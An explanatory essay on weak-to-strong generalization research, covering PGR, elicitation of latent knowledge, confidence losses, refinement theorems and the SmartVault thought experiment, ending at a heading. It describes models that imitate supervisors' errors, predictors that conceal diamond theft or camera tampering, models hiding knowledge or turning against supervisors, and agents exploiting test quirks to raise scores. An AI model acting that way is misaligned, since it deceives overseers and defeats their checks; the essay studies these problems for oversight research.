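# What weak-to-strong elicitation results imply for supervising superhuman models

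## What do weak-to-strong experiments measure?

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable model learns from a less capable model's labels and becomes more accurate than the weaker model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) named the effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* and proposed it as a way to study how people can supervise models whose work they cannot check, a problem AI developers expect to face.

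Developers steer language models largely with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate a model's answers, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. A reviewer who cannot follow the code cannot tell whether it does what the user asked or is safe to run. The ratings will contain errors, and the developer has no better ratings to train on. *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, calls people in this position "weak supervisors".

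A direct test of human supervision would need a superhuman model and someone who knew the right answers to grade it. Burns and colleagues used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a larger one in place of the superhuman model. They chose tasks with known answers, so they could withhold those answers from the larger model during training and use them afterwards to grade it.

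### The three training runs

Every model in these experiments has already gone through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. In doing so, it picks up facts and skills that nobody labelled for it. Fine-tuning is a shorter, later round of training on examples of one task. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

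For each task, the researchers fine-tuned three models. They first fine-tuned a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels for half of a dataset and had it label the other half. They then fine-tuned a large pretrained model, the strong student, on only these imperfect labels. Finally, they fine-tuned another copy of the large pretrained model on correct labels. This copy's score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of how well the large model can do the task with good supervision.

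The measure that summarises the three runs is the performance gap recovered, or PGR. In the form that *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives it, the definition is:

PGR = (strong student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor answers 60% of test questions correctly, the student 75% and the strong ceiling 90%. The gap between supervisor and ceiling is 30 points and the student recovers 15 of them, so PGR is 0.5. On a test of 100 questions, this student must have correctly answered at least 15 that its supervisor got wrong. PGR would be 0 if the student copied its supervisor perfectly, 1 if it matched the ceiling, and negative if it did worse than its supervisor.

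Performance gap recovered (PGR) is a ratio, so it can make a small gain look large. If the supervisor scores 80%, the student 81% and the ceiling 82%, PGR is 0.5, even though the student improves on the supervisor by only one percentage point. Readers also need the raw accuracies to judge the size of the gain.

### What the first experiments found

Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. Their largest set of tasks was 22 public language datasets on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment. They turned each dataset into yes-or-no questions with balanced answers, so guessing would score 50%.

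"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" reports that GPT-4, fine-tuned on labels from a model at roughly the level of GPT-2, typically recovered about half of the performance gap between that model and GPT-4 trained on correct labels. The fraction recovered, called PGR, varied a good deal with the pairing, and on the NLP tasks it rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR was about 0.25, and adding a training term that rewards the student for confidence raised it to nearly 0.8.

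Results were much worse for reward modelling. A reward model predicts which of two answers a human rater would prefer, and developers use its predictions to train the assistant itself, which makes this the task in the paper closest to real supervision. On OpenAI's own ChatGPT comparison data, the students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when supervisor and student were fairly close in compute. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models, and they left open why the results differed between the language tasks and reward modelling.

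Preference data has remained difficult for hand-tuned methods. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reports a test on public chat preferences with a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter student. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of nine AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 on the same problem in five days. The researchers then tried one of the agents' better methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, but the gain was half a percentage point, within the noise.

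### Why researchers read the gains as elicitation

One hypothesis is that a student model beats its supervisor by using latent knowledge, which is information a model holds but does not state or use by default. Elicitation means getting a model to use knowledge or skill it already has, as opposed to teaching it something new. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that with strong pretrained models, "we just need to elicit their latent knowledge".

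One argument for this view is that the student gets few labels. SciQ, a set of science questions among the 22 datasets, has about 23,000 question-and-answer pairs in the format Burns and colleagues used. Half of each dataset goes to the supervisor, so the student gets about 12,000 right-or-wrong labels, some of them mistaken, which is far too few to teach it science.

Later work has measured how little training is needed to elicit a skill that a model already has. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and the same model after full fine-tuning. This figure is not a PGR, because the gap is measured from the untuned model rather than from a weak supervisor. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports that a single training example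 was often enough to elicit a large part of a model's best performance. Both results bear only indirectly on weak supervision, because faulty labels might still train the model in the wrong direction, even when little training is needed.

Prompting provides more direct evidence. A few-shot prompt puts a few solved examples before a question without changing the model's weights. Burns and colleagues tried five-example prompts on seven of the language tasks. With correct labels in the prompt, most models did poorly, but the largest came close to fine-tuning on many of the tasks. With the weak supervisor's labels in the prompt, the largest students matched or beat plain fine-tuning on weak labels. Five examples cannot teach reading comprehension or science, so the skill must have come from pretraining, although the researchers warn that the pretraining text may have included versions of the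 tasks themselves.

If a student's knowledge comes from pretraining, a student with too little pretraining should not outperform its supervisor. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on students taken from checkpoints saved throughout the pretraining of two open models, 154 from Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B. One-billion-parameter models supervised the students on judging which of two answers was more helpful or more harmless. The earliest students, including those from roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints, did not outperform their supervisors. Students from later checkpoints did better, until the gains levelled off and began to fluctuate.

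Yao and colleagues also fitted linear probes to the models' activations, the numbers each layer produces as it processes text. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers while the model stays frozen. If a probe can separate good answers from bad ones, the activations contain that information in an easily readable form. Probe accuracy closely tracked the weak-to-strong results, with an R² of about 0.90 for Pythia on the harmlessness task, and predicted them better than the model's pretraining loss did. The close match is less surprising because the students were also linear classifiers on top of a frozen model, so both numbers reflect how well a simple readout works. The design also meant that the students could only use features the model had already learned in pretraining.

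Salience is how strongly a concept stands out in a model's representations, and so how easily training or probing finds it before other concepts. A model can represent a concept without the concept being salient. Burns and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning on weak labels makes the right concept more salient, and they tested this with probes on a subset of the language tasks. Probes trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy on the original model and 78% on a model first fine-tuned on weak labels, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on correct labels. Fine-tuning on weak labels had therefore made the correct answers easier for a probe to find, even though some of those labels were wrong. The probes still needed correct labels, so the result doesn't show whether a weak supervisor could have found the same information.

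Results from the reward modelling task suggest something similar. Before training the student on preferences, the researchers fine-tuned it to predict the text of the conversations, which raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points. Since this step included no labels showing which answer people preferred, it presumably helped by making relevant concepts more prominent. However, some of the answers came from people or stronger models, so the student may also have learned a little from their quality.

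Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a version of the salience hypothesis for small two-layer networks. In their model, a task is one direction in a d-dimensional space. They assume that pretraining has already narrowed the search to a smaller, s-dimensional subspace that contains this direction. Training on the outputs of a sufficiently accurate weak supervisor then finds the direction in a number of steps that grows as s to the power 3/2, whatever the size of d. If d is 10,000 and s is 100, that is on the order of 1,000 steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Without the subspace, any method would need on the order of 10,000 examples.

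The proof shows that this kind of elicitation can work if its assumptions hold, but it cannot show that language models satisfy them. It also makes the distinction between eliciting and teaching seem less clear, because the student starts with approximate information about the relevant direction and learns the exact direction during fine-tuning.

### Why PGR alone cannot show it

PGR compares three test scores, none of which measures what the student knew before fine-tuning. So a student that learned something new from the labels could have the same PGR as one that already knew it.

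*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) argues that, in general, accuracy, loss curves and the number of examples a model needs do not cleanly show whether training brought out a skill the model already had or taught it a new one. A skill that a model has but does not display looks the same from outside as a skill it lacks, and both can improve with training. The paper proposes measuring how much usable information the model absorbs during training. It starts from the model's loss on each label, in bits, which is one bit for a yes-or-no label when the model is guessing evenly and close to zero when it is confident and right. Excess description length is the sum of the losses on each training label just before the model learns from it, minus the finished model's total loss on the same number of fresh labels.

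Suppose two models both start by guessing, with a loss of one bit per label, and both finish at 0.1 bits with the same test accuracy. The first reaches its final loss after a single example, so its excess description length is 0.9 bits. The second improves steadily over 1,000 examples, for an excess of about 450 bits. Their accuracies would give the same PGR, but the first pattern suggests that the model already had the skill, while the second suggests that it learned the skill during training. *Bits That Count* applies the measure to several model families and finds that eliciting a skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to comparable performance.

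A student can also achieve a positive PGR without any stored knowledge. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so only the output weights are trained. The teacher is narrow and fits the true answers as well as its size allows. The student is extremely wide, has had no pretraining and is trained only on the teacher's answers. It learns the broad pattern in those answers before it learns the teacher's particular errors, so stopping training at the right moment keeps the pattern and avoids most of the errors. If training never stops, the student eventually reproduces the teacher.

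For a simple target and a well-chosen stopping time, the student's error shrinks in proportion to the square of the teacher's error. A teacher with an error of 0.1 could then have a student with an error of 0.01, up to a constant factor. A network that wide would have almost no error if it trained on the target itself, so the PGR, calculated from errors, would be near 0.9. This result depends on a mathematical approximation that simulations support. Burns and colleagues saw a related effect with a language model's activations. When they flipped correct labels at random, the student was substantially more accurate than the labels it learned from, because random errors have no pattern to learn.

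It is uncertain how far this applies to language models. Yao and colleagues prove nearly the opposite for a harder kind of target, where a student with no pretraining fails even on correct labels, though they accept that gains are possible without pretraining in other settings. This proof and their results on saved copies of real models make it likely that pretraining accounts for much of the gain on language tasks. The share that comes from averaging out the supervisor's errors would need to be measured separately.

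Some of the gain may also come from teaching rather than elicitation. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained 12 pairs of models on 15 datasets and found that students gained more on tasks where their mistakes overlapped less with their supervisor's. They take this as a sign of complementary knowledge, meaning that the supervisor passes on things it gets right and the student does not. If so, a student could in principle exceed the strong ceiling by combining its own knowledge with its supervisor's. But the correlation also fits elicitation, because a student that makes different mistakes from its supervisor is better able to correct the supervisor's.

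A high PGR can even come from quirks of the test. Wen and colleagues' AI agents found that the most common answer to a problem in the mathematics dataset was often correct. In the coding dataset, the agents grouped solutions by the model that wrote them and worked out which groups were more often correct. These tricks used neither the weak labels nor the student's latent knowledge. Wen and colleagues kept the main search on the chat data because it was harder to exploit this way.

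### Two readings of the results

Even if elicitation explains most of the gains on language tasks, researchers can draw opposite lessons about supervising a model that knows more than any person.

On the optimistic reading, superhuman models will represent the truth in an accessible form, so a weak signal will be enough to select it even when the people giving the signal get many answers wrong.

On the pessimistic reading, superhuman knowledge may not be salient to the model, may be represented only in concepts that people lack, or may never have been in the pretraining data. Training on a weak supervisor's labels could then fail to elicit it, and the model could learn something else that fits the labels, such as predicting what the supervisor would say.

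## Why might a superhuman model need only a weak pointer?

On the optimistic reading, people's labels only have to point a model to the right concept among those it already has. Burns and colleagues argue that if a model can write complicated code, it should also know whether the code does what the user asked. Its supervisor then only has to "elicit what the strong model already knows" rather than teach it a new skill.

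In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (2023), Jan Leike, a co-author of that paper, suggested training a large model on questions that people can answer, so that it would generalize the concept of truth to questions they cannot. The people's answers could be less accurate than the model's own. Collin Burns, the first author of the weak-to-strong paper, had earlier tried to do without people's answers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues looked for a model's knowledge directly in its activations. They reasoned that a model trained to imitate people may copy their errors, and that a model trained for high ratings may make errors that the raters miss.

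The optimistic argument has four premises:

1. A model that can do a task represents what makes the result good.
2. Training can easily find that representation.
3. Weak labels favour that representation over its rivals.
4. All of this still holds for work that no person can judge.

### Does a model that writes good code know that the code is good?

A model that can do a task probably represents much of what makes the result good. Pretraining text includes code by careful and careless programmers, and a model predicts the next line better if it represents which kind wrote the code. To write code that fits a request, it also has to track what the user asked for and what remains to be done. But a model could choose good lines one at a time without ever computing whether the finished program is good.

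The premise is also more plausible for some judgements than for others. Burns and colleagues hope to elicit judgements about, among other things, whether code follows the user's instructions, whether it has security holes and whether a statement is true. A model can hardly write the right program without representing the instructions, but it could write a working program without representing the fact that the program leaves a database open to attack.

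The pretraining data for the GPT-4 models included chess games between players rated 1800 or higher. These games record the moves people made, good or bad. The puzzles in the weak-to-strong experiments asked for the best move, and larger models found it more often even without fine-tuning. This suggests that they had learned something about which moves are good. However, strong players often make the best move, so the models may have found it by predicting what such players would do.

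### Is the right concept easy to find?

The plan that Burns and colleagues describe also depends on a superhuman model having a concept, such as honesty, that extends to new cases as people would want if they understood everything the model did. The concept must be natural enough to the model for people to elicit it. A model might instead represent a concept, such as whether its code is safe, in such a tangled form that training never elicits it. The researchers list this among the assumptions that need testing.

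One reason a weak pointer might be enough is that truth has a structure few other concepts share. A statement and its negation cannot both be true, and a true statement stays true when reworded. Researchers can check for this consistency even on questions whose answers nobody knows, which narrows the search for the model's concept of truth. However, the concept of "what a well-informed person would believe" passes most of the same checks.

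An experiment with images shows that a concept can be easy to find in a model even if the model learned it without labels. Burns and colleagues trained a linear probe on the activations of DINO, a vision model that learns from unlabeled images. The probe's training labels came from AlexNet, an older network that classified 56.6% of the test images correctly. The probe reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% for a classifier trained on correct labels, so its PGR was about 0.42. DINO's activations must already have separated the categories well enough for the probe to learn them from faulty labels. But people had chosen and named these categories, so the result is only weak evidence about concepts that people struggle to judge.

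### How many labels does it take to point?

Suppose that a model contains 1,024 concepts, each equally likely to be what people mean by "true", and that each concept gives a yes-or-no answer to every question. Identifying the right concept takes 10 bits of information, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves one. A label that is always right provides at most one bit, so ten well-chosen questions could be enough.

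A label that is right only 70% of the time carries much less. If the errors are independent, the most it can carry is:

1 + 0.7 log₂(0.7) + 0.3 log₂(0.3) ≈ 0.12 bits

Dividing 10 bits by this amount gives roughly 84 labels, the minimum for any method. A developer could use a simple method that needs more labels, which is to count how many labels each candidate matches and pick the candidate with the most. The true concept will match about 70% of the labels, and a rival whose answers are unrelated to the truth will match about 50%. With around 270 labels, the developer would pick the true concept at least 99% of the time.

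The number of labels needed grows slowly with the number of candidates. A million candidates would take about 20 bits, or at least 168 labels. Label accuracy matters more. For 1,024 candidates, the minimum rises to about 340 labels at 60% accuracy and about 35,000 at 51%, which developers could still collect. If people's errors were pure noise, their labels could therefore point to the truth even when barely more accurate than chance.

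The same arithmetic applies to the first experiments. If the student's roughly 12,000 labels on the SciQ science questions were 70% accurate, they would carry at most about 1,400 bits, or less than 200 bytes.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the truth is among the candidates, but either assumption may not hold. If people make systematic errors, a concept that includes those errors can fit the labels better than the truth does, and collecting more labels makes this worse. If the truth is not among the candidates, the labels can only select a different concept.

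### Do students prefer the truth to their supervisor's errors?

In the language model experiments, students seemed to learn the truth more easily than their supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with those mistakes less often than smaller students, even though training pushed all of them to copy the supervisor's labels and the larger ones had more capacity to do so.

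This preference has limits. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, points out that weak-to-strong generalization depends on the student not fitting the labels too well. On the ChatGPT preference data, students much larger than their supervisors often improved at first and then got worse before completing one pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best point would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points, but a developer needs the correct answers to find that point.

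Burns and colleagues also tested what happens when the student can easily copy its supervisor. They added the supervisor's opinion to each question and then asked for the student's own answer. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. They expect superhuman models to be very good at predicting what people will say, so this artificial case may resemble human supervision of those models more closely than the main experiments do.

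Fine-tuning on weak labels can even hide a skill the model already has. On the chess puzzles, students with much weaker supervisors sometimes did worse than the same models without fine-tuning.

### How can training let the student overrule its supervisor?

If the student already knows the answer, training should let it disagree with a wrong label. Burns and colleagues tried to achieve this with an auxiliary confidence loss. A loss is a penalty that training tries to reduce, and theirs has two parts:

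L(f) = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

Here x is a question, f(x) is the student's probability that the answer is yes, and f_w(x) is the supervisor's. The student's own answer, f̂_t(x), is 1 if f(x) is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise. CE is cross-entropy, which measures how badly the student's probability fits a target. The weight α sets how much the student's own answer counts.

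Training proceeds as follows:

1. The student gives a probability for each question in a small batch.
2. The training program sets t so that exactly half of these probabilities lie above it, because yes and no are equally common in the data. It then rounds each probability to 1 or 0.
3. It calculates the loss from both the weak labels and the rounded answers, and adjusts the student's weights to reduce it.
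4. Over the first 20% of training, it raises α steadily from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students, or to 0.5 for the others. The weak labels therefore have most influence at the start.

This is equivalent to training the student towards a blended target, (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂_t(x). Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, the student gives it 0.9, and α is 0.75. Ordinary training would pull the student towards 0.3. With the student's answer rounded to 1, the blended target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student keeps its answer and becomes only slightly less sure.

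Once α passes 0.5, the target always falls on the same side of 0.5 as the student's rounded answer, whatever the weak label is. For the largest students, this happens about 13% of the way through training. The weak labels must therefore point the student in the right direction before then, because afterward they can only moderate its answers.

The method worked best at the largest gap between supervisor and student, as the optimistic argument would predict, raising median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. Students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes, and in a handful of cases they matched the correct answers more closely than the labels they had trained on. For large gaps, the possible gain from stopping training at the best moment also shrank, from about 15 percentage points of PGR to about 5.

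The confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students, and it often helped little when supervisor and student were close in size. When copying the supervisor was trivial, the average performance gap recovered (PGR) was only 0.046. Setting the loss's threshold also requires knowing roughly how common each answer is, which is practical only when there are few possible answers. The loss strengthens confident mistakes as readily as correct answers, so it helps only if the student is usually right when it disagrees with its supervisor.

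### What do the theorems prove?

Several theorems show that weak labels can elicit knowledge, but they start from a strong model that already contains most of what it needs.

*A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) treats a strong model as a mixture of concepts, such as personas. The model uses concept k with probability αₖ, and people want it to use one particular concept, k*. The weak supervisor demonstrates the right concept but gives worse answers. In the paper's running example, k* is talking like a pirate. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, the weak model Falcon-7B replied in pirate talk that it was John Wayne, but the actor was Paul Newman.

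Fine-tuning on such answers teaches the model the persona and the errors together. Somerstep and colleagues prove, for a simple linear version of the problem, that extra labels cannot fix this. The original model has the wrong persona, the weak labels contain factual errors, and no compromise between them gives the right persona with the right facts.

An alternative is label refinement. The strong model reads a prompt containing weakly labelled examples, infers the concept and writes its own answers. Developers then fine-tune it on those answers. For example, after reading Falcon's pirate-style answers to other questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo kept the pirate talk and correctly named Paul Newman.

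The theorem bounds the error that remains after refinement. Ignoring constant factors, the part that comes from inferring the wrong concept is at most

Σ (αₖ / αₖ*) · e^(−nρ), summed over every concept k other than k*

where n is the number of examples in the prompt and ρ measures how much each example helps. The error shrinks exponentially as n grows. Take ρ = 1/32, the value when the strong model's outputs and the supervisor's errors each contribute one unit of noise. If the right concept starts with a probability of 1 in 1,024, this part of the error falls below 0.01 after about 370 examples. If it starts at one in a million, about 590 examples are enough. If it starts at zero, the bound is infinite and the guarantee disappears.

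In this model, a faint concept is only slightly harder to elicit than a prominent one, as long as it is present at all. The theorem also assumes that the supervisor makes no systematic errors that favour a wrong concept.

Ordinary weak training did worse in Somerstep and colleagues' experiments than in those of Burns and colleagues. On two sets of mathematics problems, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on weaker models' solutions often made it worse than it was before. Refinement improved GPT-3.5 Turbo but helped a newer model, GPT-4o-mini, only a little. Somerstep and colleagues argue that weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only if the student beats its own untuned version, a comparison that performance gap recovered (PGR) does not include.

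Another experiment roughly approximated the confidence loss by training GPT-4o-mini on two answers to each question, one from the weak model and one of its own. With Llama 2 7B as the supervisor, the student scored 7.9 out of 10 for content on a truthfulness test but only 2.4 for pirate style. Refinement scored 7.3 for content and 8.0 for style. Reinforcing the student's own answers protected its accuracy but also preserved its usual way of speaking. This suggests the confidence loss works best when the behaviour people want is already close to the student's default.

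Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) later proved in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* that refinement has a weakness too. A prompt of limited length usually leaves some uncertainty about which concept people want. If the model gives the right concept 90% of the weight, about one new answer in ten comes from the wrong concept, and producing more answers in the same way does not reduce that share.

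Somerstep and colleagues describe an idealised procedure that avoids this error. It separates the concepts in the strong model's own outputs, uses the weak labels to work out which concepts people want and in what proportions, and builds the final model from the strong model's versions of those concepts. With enough data, the procedure converges on the target.

In a simple version with personas, they sorted the strong model's outputs into clusters, chose the cluster most similar to the weak answers and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on it. The model learned the persona without losing accuracy. This is close to pure pointing, since the weak answers served only to choose a cluster. But they assumed from the start that the desired persona was in the mixture. Their theorem likewise assumes that the original model and the target share the same concepts and differ only in how often they use them. They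 say the procedure may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

Awano and Suzuki assume less about the target, since their student initially encodes only the subspace that contains it. In a simulation with 1,024 dimensions and a 128-dimensional subspace, many of the relevant neurons reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the target, where 1 is perfect. Neurons for a second task kept almost all of their original alignment.

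However, their theorem does not show that the student beats its supervisor on the target task, because the supervisor's own error limits the accuracy guaranteed for the student's direction. The student's advantage is that it learns the target while keeping other skills that the specialised supervisor never had. The proof also covers only the first of the network's two layers, so it describes what the student represents but not how well it would score.

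These proofs assume that the strong model already contains the right concept, or most of the information needed to find it, and then show how weak labels can elicit it. Optimists and pessimists disagree about that assumption, and whether it would hold for a superhuman model is an empirical question. The proofs are still useful because they specify what a model must contain for elicitation to work and which training methods might fail to use it.

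### Does the argument hold above human level?

One argument for extending the optimistic reading to superhuman models is that working out the truth can help a model predict text. If a list of extremely hard questions gives the correct answer to each, a good predictor should predict that the next answer will be correct too. The model would then represent whether an answer is true, even if no person knew.

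But people cannot write such a list without already having the answers. Ordinary human text helps a model little here, because the best prediction of what an author will write includes the author's mistakes. A model could have superhuman knowledge and still not use it to judge whether a sentence is true.

Burns and colleagues also assume that a pretrained model will have no long-term goals of its own and so will not be deceptive. A model trying to hide what it knew could defeat a method that relies on the model's confident answers.

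Leike makes the claim easier to defend by limiting how far above human level the models can be. The techniques he discusses are for models with up to about 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude) the effective pretraining compute of a human-level model. In his rough scheme, superintelligence starts at more than ten orders of magnitude, and he would leave aligning it to automated researchers that people had already aligned. He suggests that ordinary weak-to-strong training might cover one of the four orders of magnitude. Another one or two could be covered because judging work is easier than doing it, and other forms of oversight would cover the rest. He describes these numbers as mostly illustrative.

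Developers could also cross a large gap in small steps, with each model supervising a slightly stronger one. Burns and colleagues tested this on chess by placing two intermediate models between the supervisor and the final student. This raised PGR, especially for the largest students. In preliminary tests, the same approach helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

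Even Leike does not want to rely on a weak pointer alone, because using one on questions that nobody can check involves what he calls a "leap of faith on generalization". He warns that a superhuman model would probably recognise those questions, which makes them a natural place for it to turn against its supervisors. He suggests that weak-to-strong training could still be used to check models trained in other ways.

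## In what ways could a weak pointer fail?

The pessimistic reading covers three failures: the truth may not be salient to the model, the model's knowledge may not match any human concept, or the model may lack the knowledge.

These failures look similar in the trained model's behavior: it agrees with its supervisors on the cases they can judge and gives plausible answers on the rest. But they need different remedies, because better labels may be enough to find a concept the model represents only faintly, while no labels can elicit knowledge it doesn't have.

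### Knowledge that is not salient

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a simple example of a concept that a model has but does not apply by default. The researchers made pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and counted that one as better. They then had Llama 70B judge which poem was better, using a method that needs no labels and instead looks for answers that fit together according to the model. The judgments were no more accurate than guessing. A language model can easily detect the word "sun", but nothing in the question makes the word relevant.

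A modest number of labels would probably solve this, because few other concepts would match them. But labels can fail when a more prominent concept also fits. Suppose reviewers label programs as safe or unsafe and tend to trust tidy code. The model represents both tidiness and the flaws that make a program unsafe, but tidiness stands out more, so training on the labels selects tidiness. The reviewers would see a model that agrees with them about most programs, including tidy ones whose flaws they missed. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that most of the methods they tested picked out the most salient feature rather than the one specified in the prompt.

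Correct labels for some tidy but unsafe programs would expose the mistake, so this is the easiest of the failures to repair, provided someone can find such programs.

### The diamond in the vault

Even if the model has a prominent concept of truth, the concept of what the supervisor would say fits the labels at least as well. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains this problem with a thought experiment about an AI system that guards a diamond.

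The system runs a building called the SmartVault, which is full of sensors and machinery. People can watch the diamond through a camera but do not know how to work the machinery. The system chooses its actions as follows:

1. A model called the predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions.
2. It forecasts what the camera will show if the system carries out those actions.
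3. Another model, trained on people's judgements, rates the forecast footage.
4. The system carries out the actions with the best rating.

Some actions would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. These actions could get a high rating because the footage would still look perfect. To forecast that the camera would go on showing a diamond, the predictor must have represented the tampering in some way, and people need to get that information out of it.

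The obvious method is to give the predictor an extra output, called the reporter, that uses the same internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can tell what happened. They would then rely on easy-to-hard generalization for correct answers in hard cases.

Two very different reporters would do perfectly in this training. The direct translator puts the predictor's own representation of the situation into human terms. The human simulator uses only the actions and the footage to work out what a person who saw them would conclude. If a thief openly takes the diamond, both reporters answer that it is gone. If a thief leaves a convincing fake, the direct translator still gives that answer, but the human simulator answers that the diamond is still there. Developers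 who can label only the easy cases cannot tell which reporter they have.

### Why do weak labels favour imitation?

The human simulator is an example of supervisor imitation, in which a model learns to predict what the supervisor would say, including any errors. If the labels are perfect, the human simulator and the direct translator fit them equally well. A single human mistake in the labels makes the simulator fit better, because only the simulator reproduces the mistake.

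The earlier calculation, with 1,024 candidate concepts and labels that were right 70% of the time, can show how large this advantage becomes. It gave a minimum of 84 labels, assuming independent errors. Suppose instead that the errors are systematic, so a model that understood the supervisor could predict every one, and that the candidates also include "what the supervisor would say".

One way to compare candidates is to add up how surprising the labels are under each, in bits. If a label has a 70% chance of matching the truth, a match adds log₂(1/0.7) ≈ 0.51 bits to the truth's total and a mismatch adds log₂(1/0.3) ≈ 1.74 bits. Of 84 labels, about 59 match the truth and 25 do not, for a total of about 74 bits. "What the supervisor would say" fits every label, so its total is zero. The labels therefore favor it over the truth by about 74 bits, or odds of roughly 2 × 10²² to 1.

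Each further label adds about 0.88 bits to the lead, so the roughly 12,000 labels that students received on the SciQ science questions would bring it to about 10,600 bits. Pretraining might make the truth more likely at the start, but that only delays the result. If the truth began a million times more likely than imitation, imitation would catch up after 23 labels. It would take about 250 labels if they were 99% accurate, and about 1,750 if they were 99.9% accurate.

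A model that imitates people's labels can beat the truth even if the imitation is imperfect. People disagree with one another and make careless mistakes, so no model could predict all their labels, but one that predicted 85% of them would still lead the truth by about 23 bits after 84 labels.

These figures describe an ideal learner that ranks candidates by how well they fit. Neural networks only approximate this, and a developer can stop training early. Burns and colleagues nevertheless expect plain training on weak labels to lead to the same outcome given infinite data, with perfect imitation and a PGR of zero.

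Christiano and colleagues are fairly hopeful that developers could deal with labelling errors. Developers could penalise only answers that people are confident are wrong, use an AI critic to point out how a label might be mistaken, and recheck the few labels with an unusually large effect on the reporter. A few remaining errors would do no harm if training already favoured the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues worry more that training might produce the human simulator even when every label is correct.

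In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved formal versions of both problems for "robustly capable" agents, which earn the highest expected reward however their environment changes. If the evaluator makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, every such agent ends up answering as the evaluator would. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an agent that imitates the evaluator. For example, an engineer might correctly label ordinary code but miss subtle flaws in harder code. A model trained on the ordinary code could learn to predict either correctness or the engineer's opinion, because both match the labels.

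The result for perfect feedback assumes that training doesn't favor any agent over others that perform equally well. Optimists reject that assumption because they expect pretraining to make the truth easier to learn than the alternatives. The proof doesn't rule this out, but it implies that any bias toward the truth must come from something other than feedback on the model's answers.

### Can developers rule out the human simulator?

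Christiano and colleagues looked for such a preference by playing a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a possible situation in which the method produces a dishonest reporter. One coherent counterexample, however unlikely, defeats the method.

Some proposals try to label situations that would fool an ordinary observer. For example, a person could operate the vault, deliberately trick other people and then record what really happened. A bad reporter could still get these cases right by simulating a more thorough observer who checks for every trick a person might devise. AI assistants could then teach people more about how the vault works, but training may give the predictor knowledge that would take far more computing power to discover and explain through science. For example, an attack could corrupt computer memory through a physical effect unknown to people,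 and a reporter that simulated even the best-informed person would miss it.

Other proposals penalise a reporter for how it reaches its answers. A penalty on complexity could favour simulating a person over direct translation if the predictor is large enough. Simulating a person requires a model of everything that person understands, but the size of that model is fixed, while a direct translator may have to grow with the predictor. A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness, though the researchers think it is more promising because the direct translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done.

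*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also considers penalising reporters that depend on the last things the predictor works out, such as the finished footage. A direct translator could answer as soon as the predictor had established that the diamond was gone. The counterexample is a robber who rigs the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody will notice. The predictor can then establish that people will believe the diamond is safe before it establishes whether the robber takes it. A reporter trained to answer early could therefore learn to answer that the diamond is safe.

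In the game, the researchers found a way for every proposal to fail. This is weak evidence about what training usually produces, because they asked only whether each method could fail. They thought it plausible that direct translation would be the most natural way for a reporter to answer, and Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%.

### Knowledge with no human counterpart

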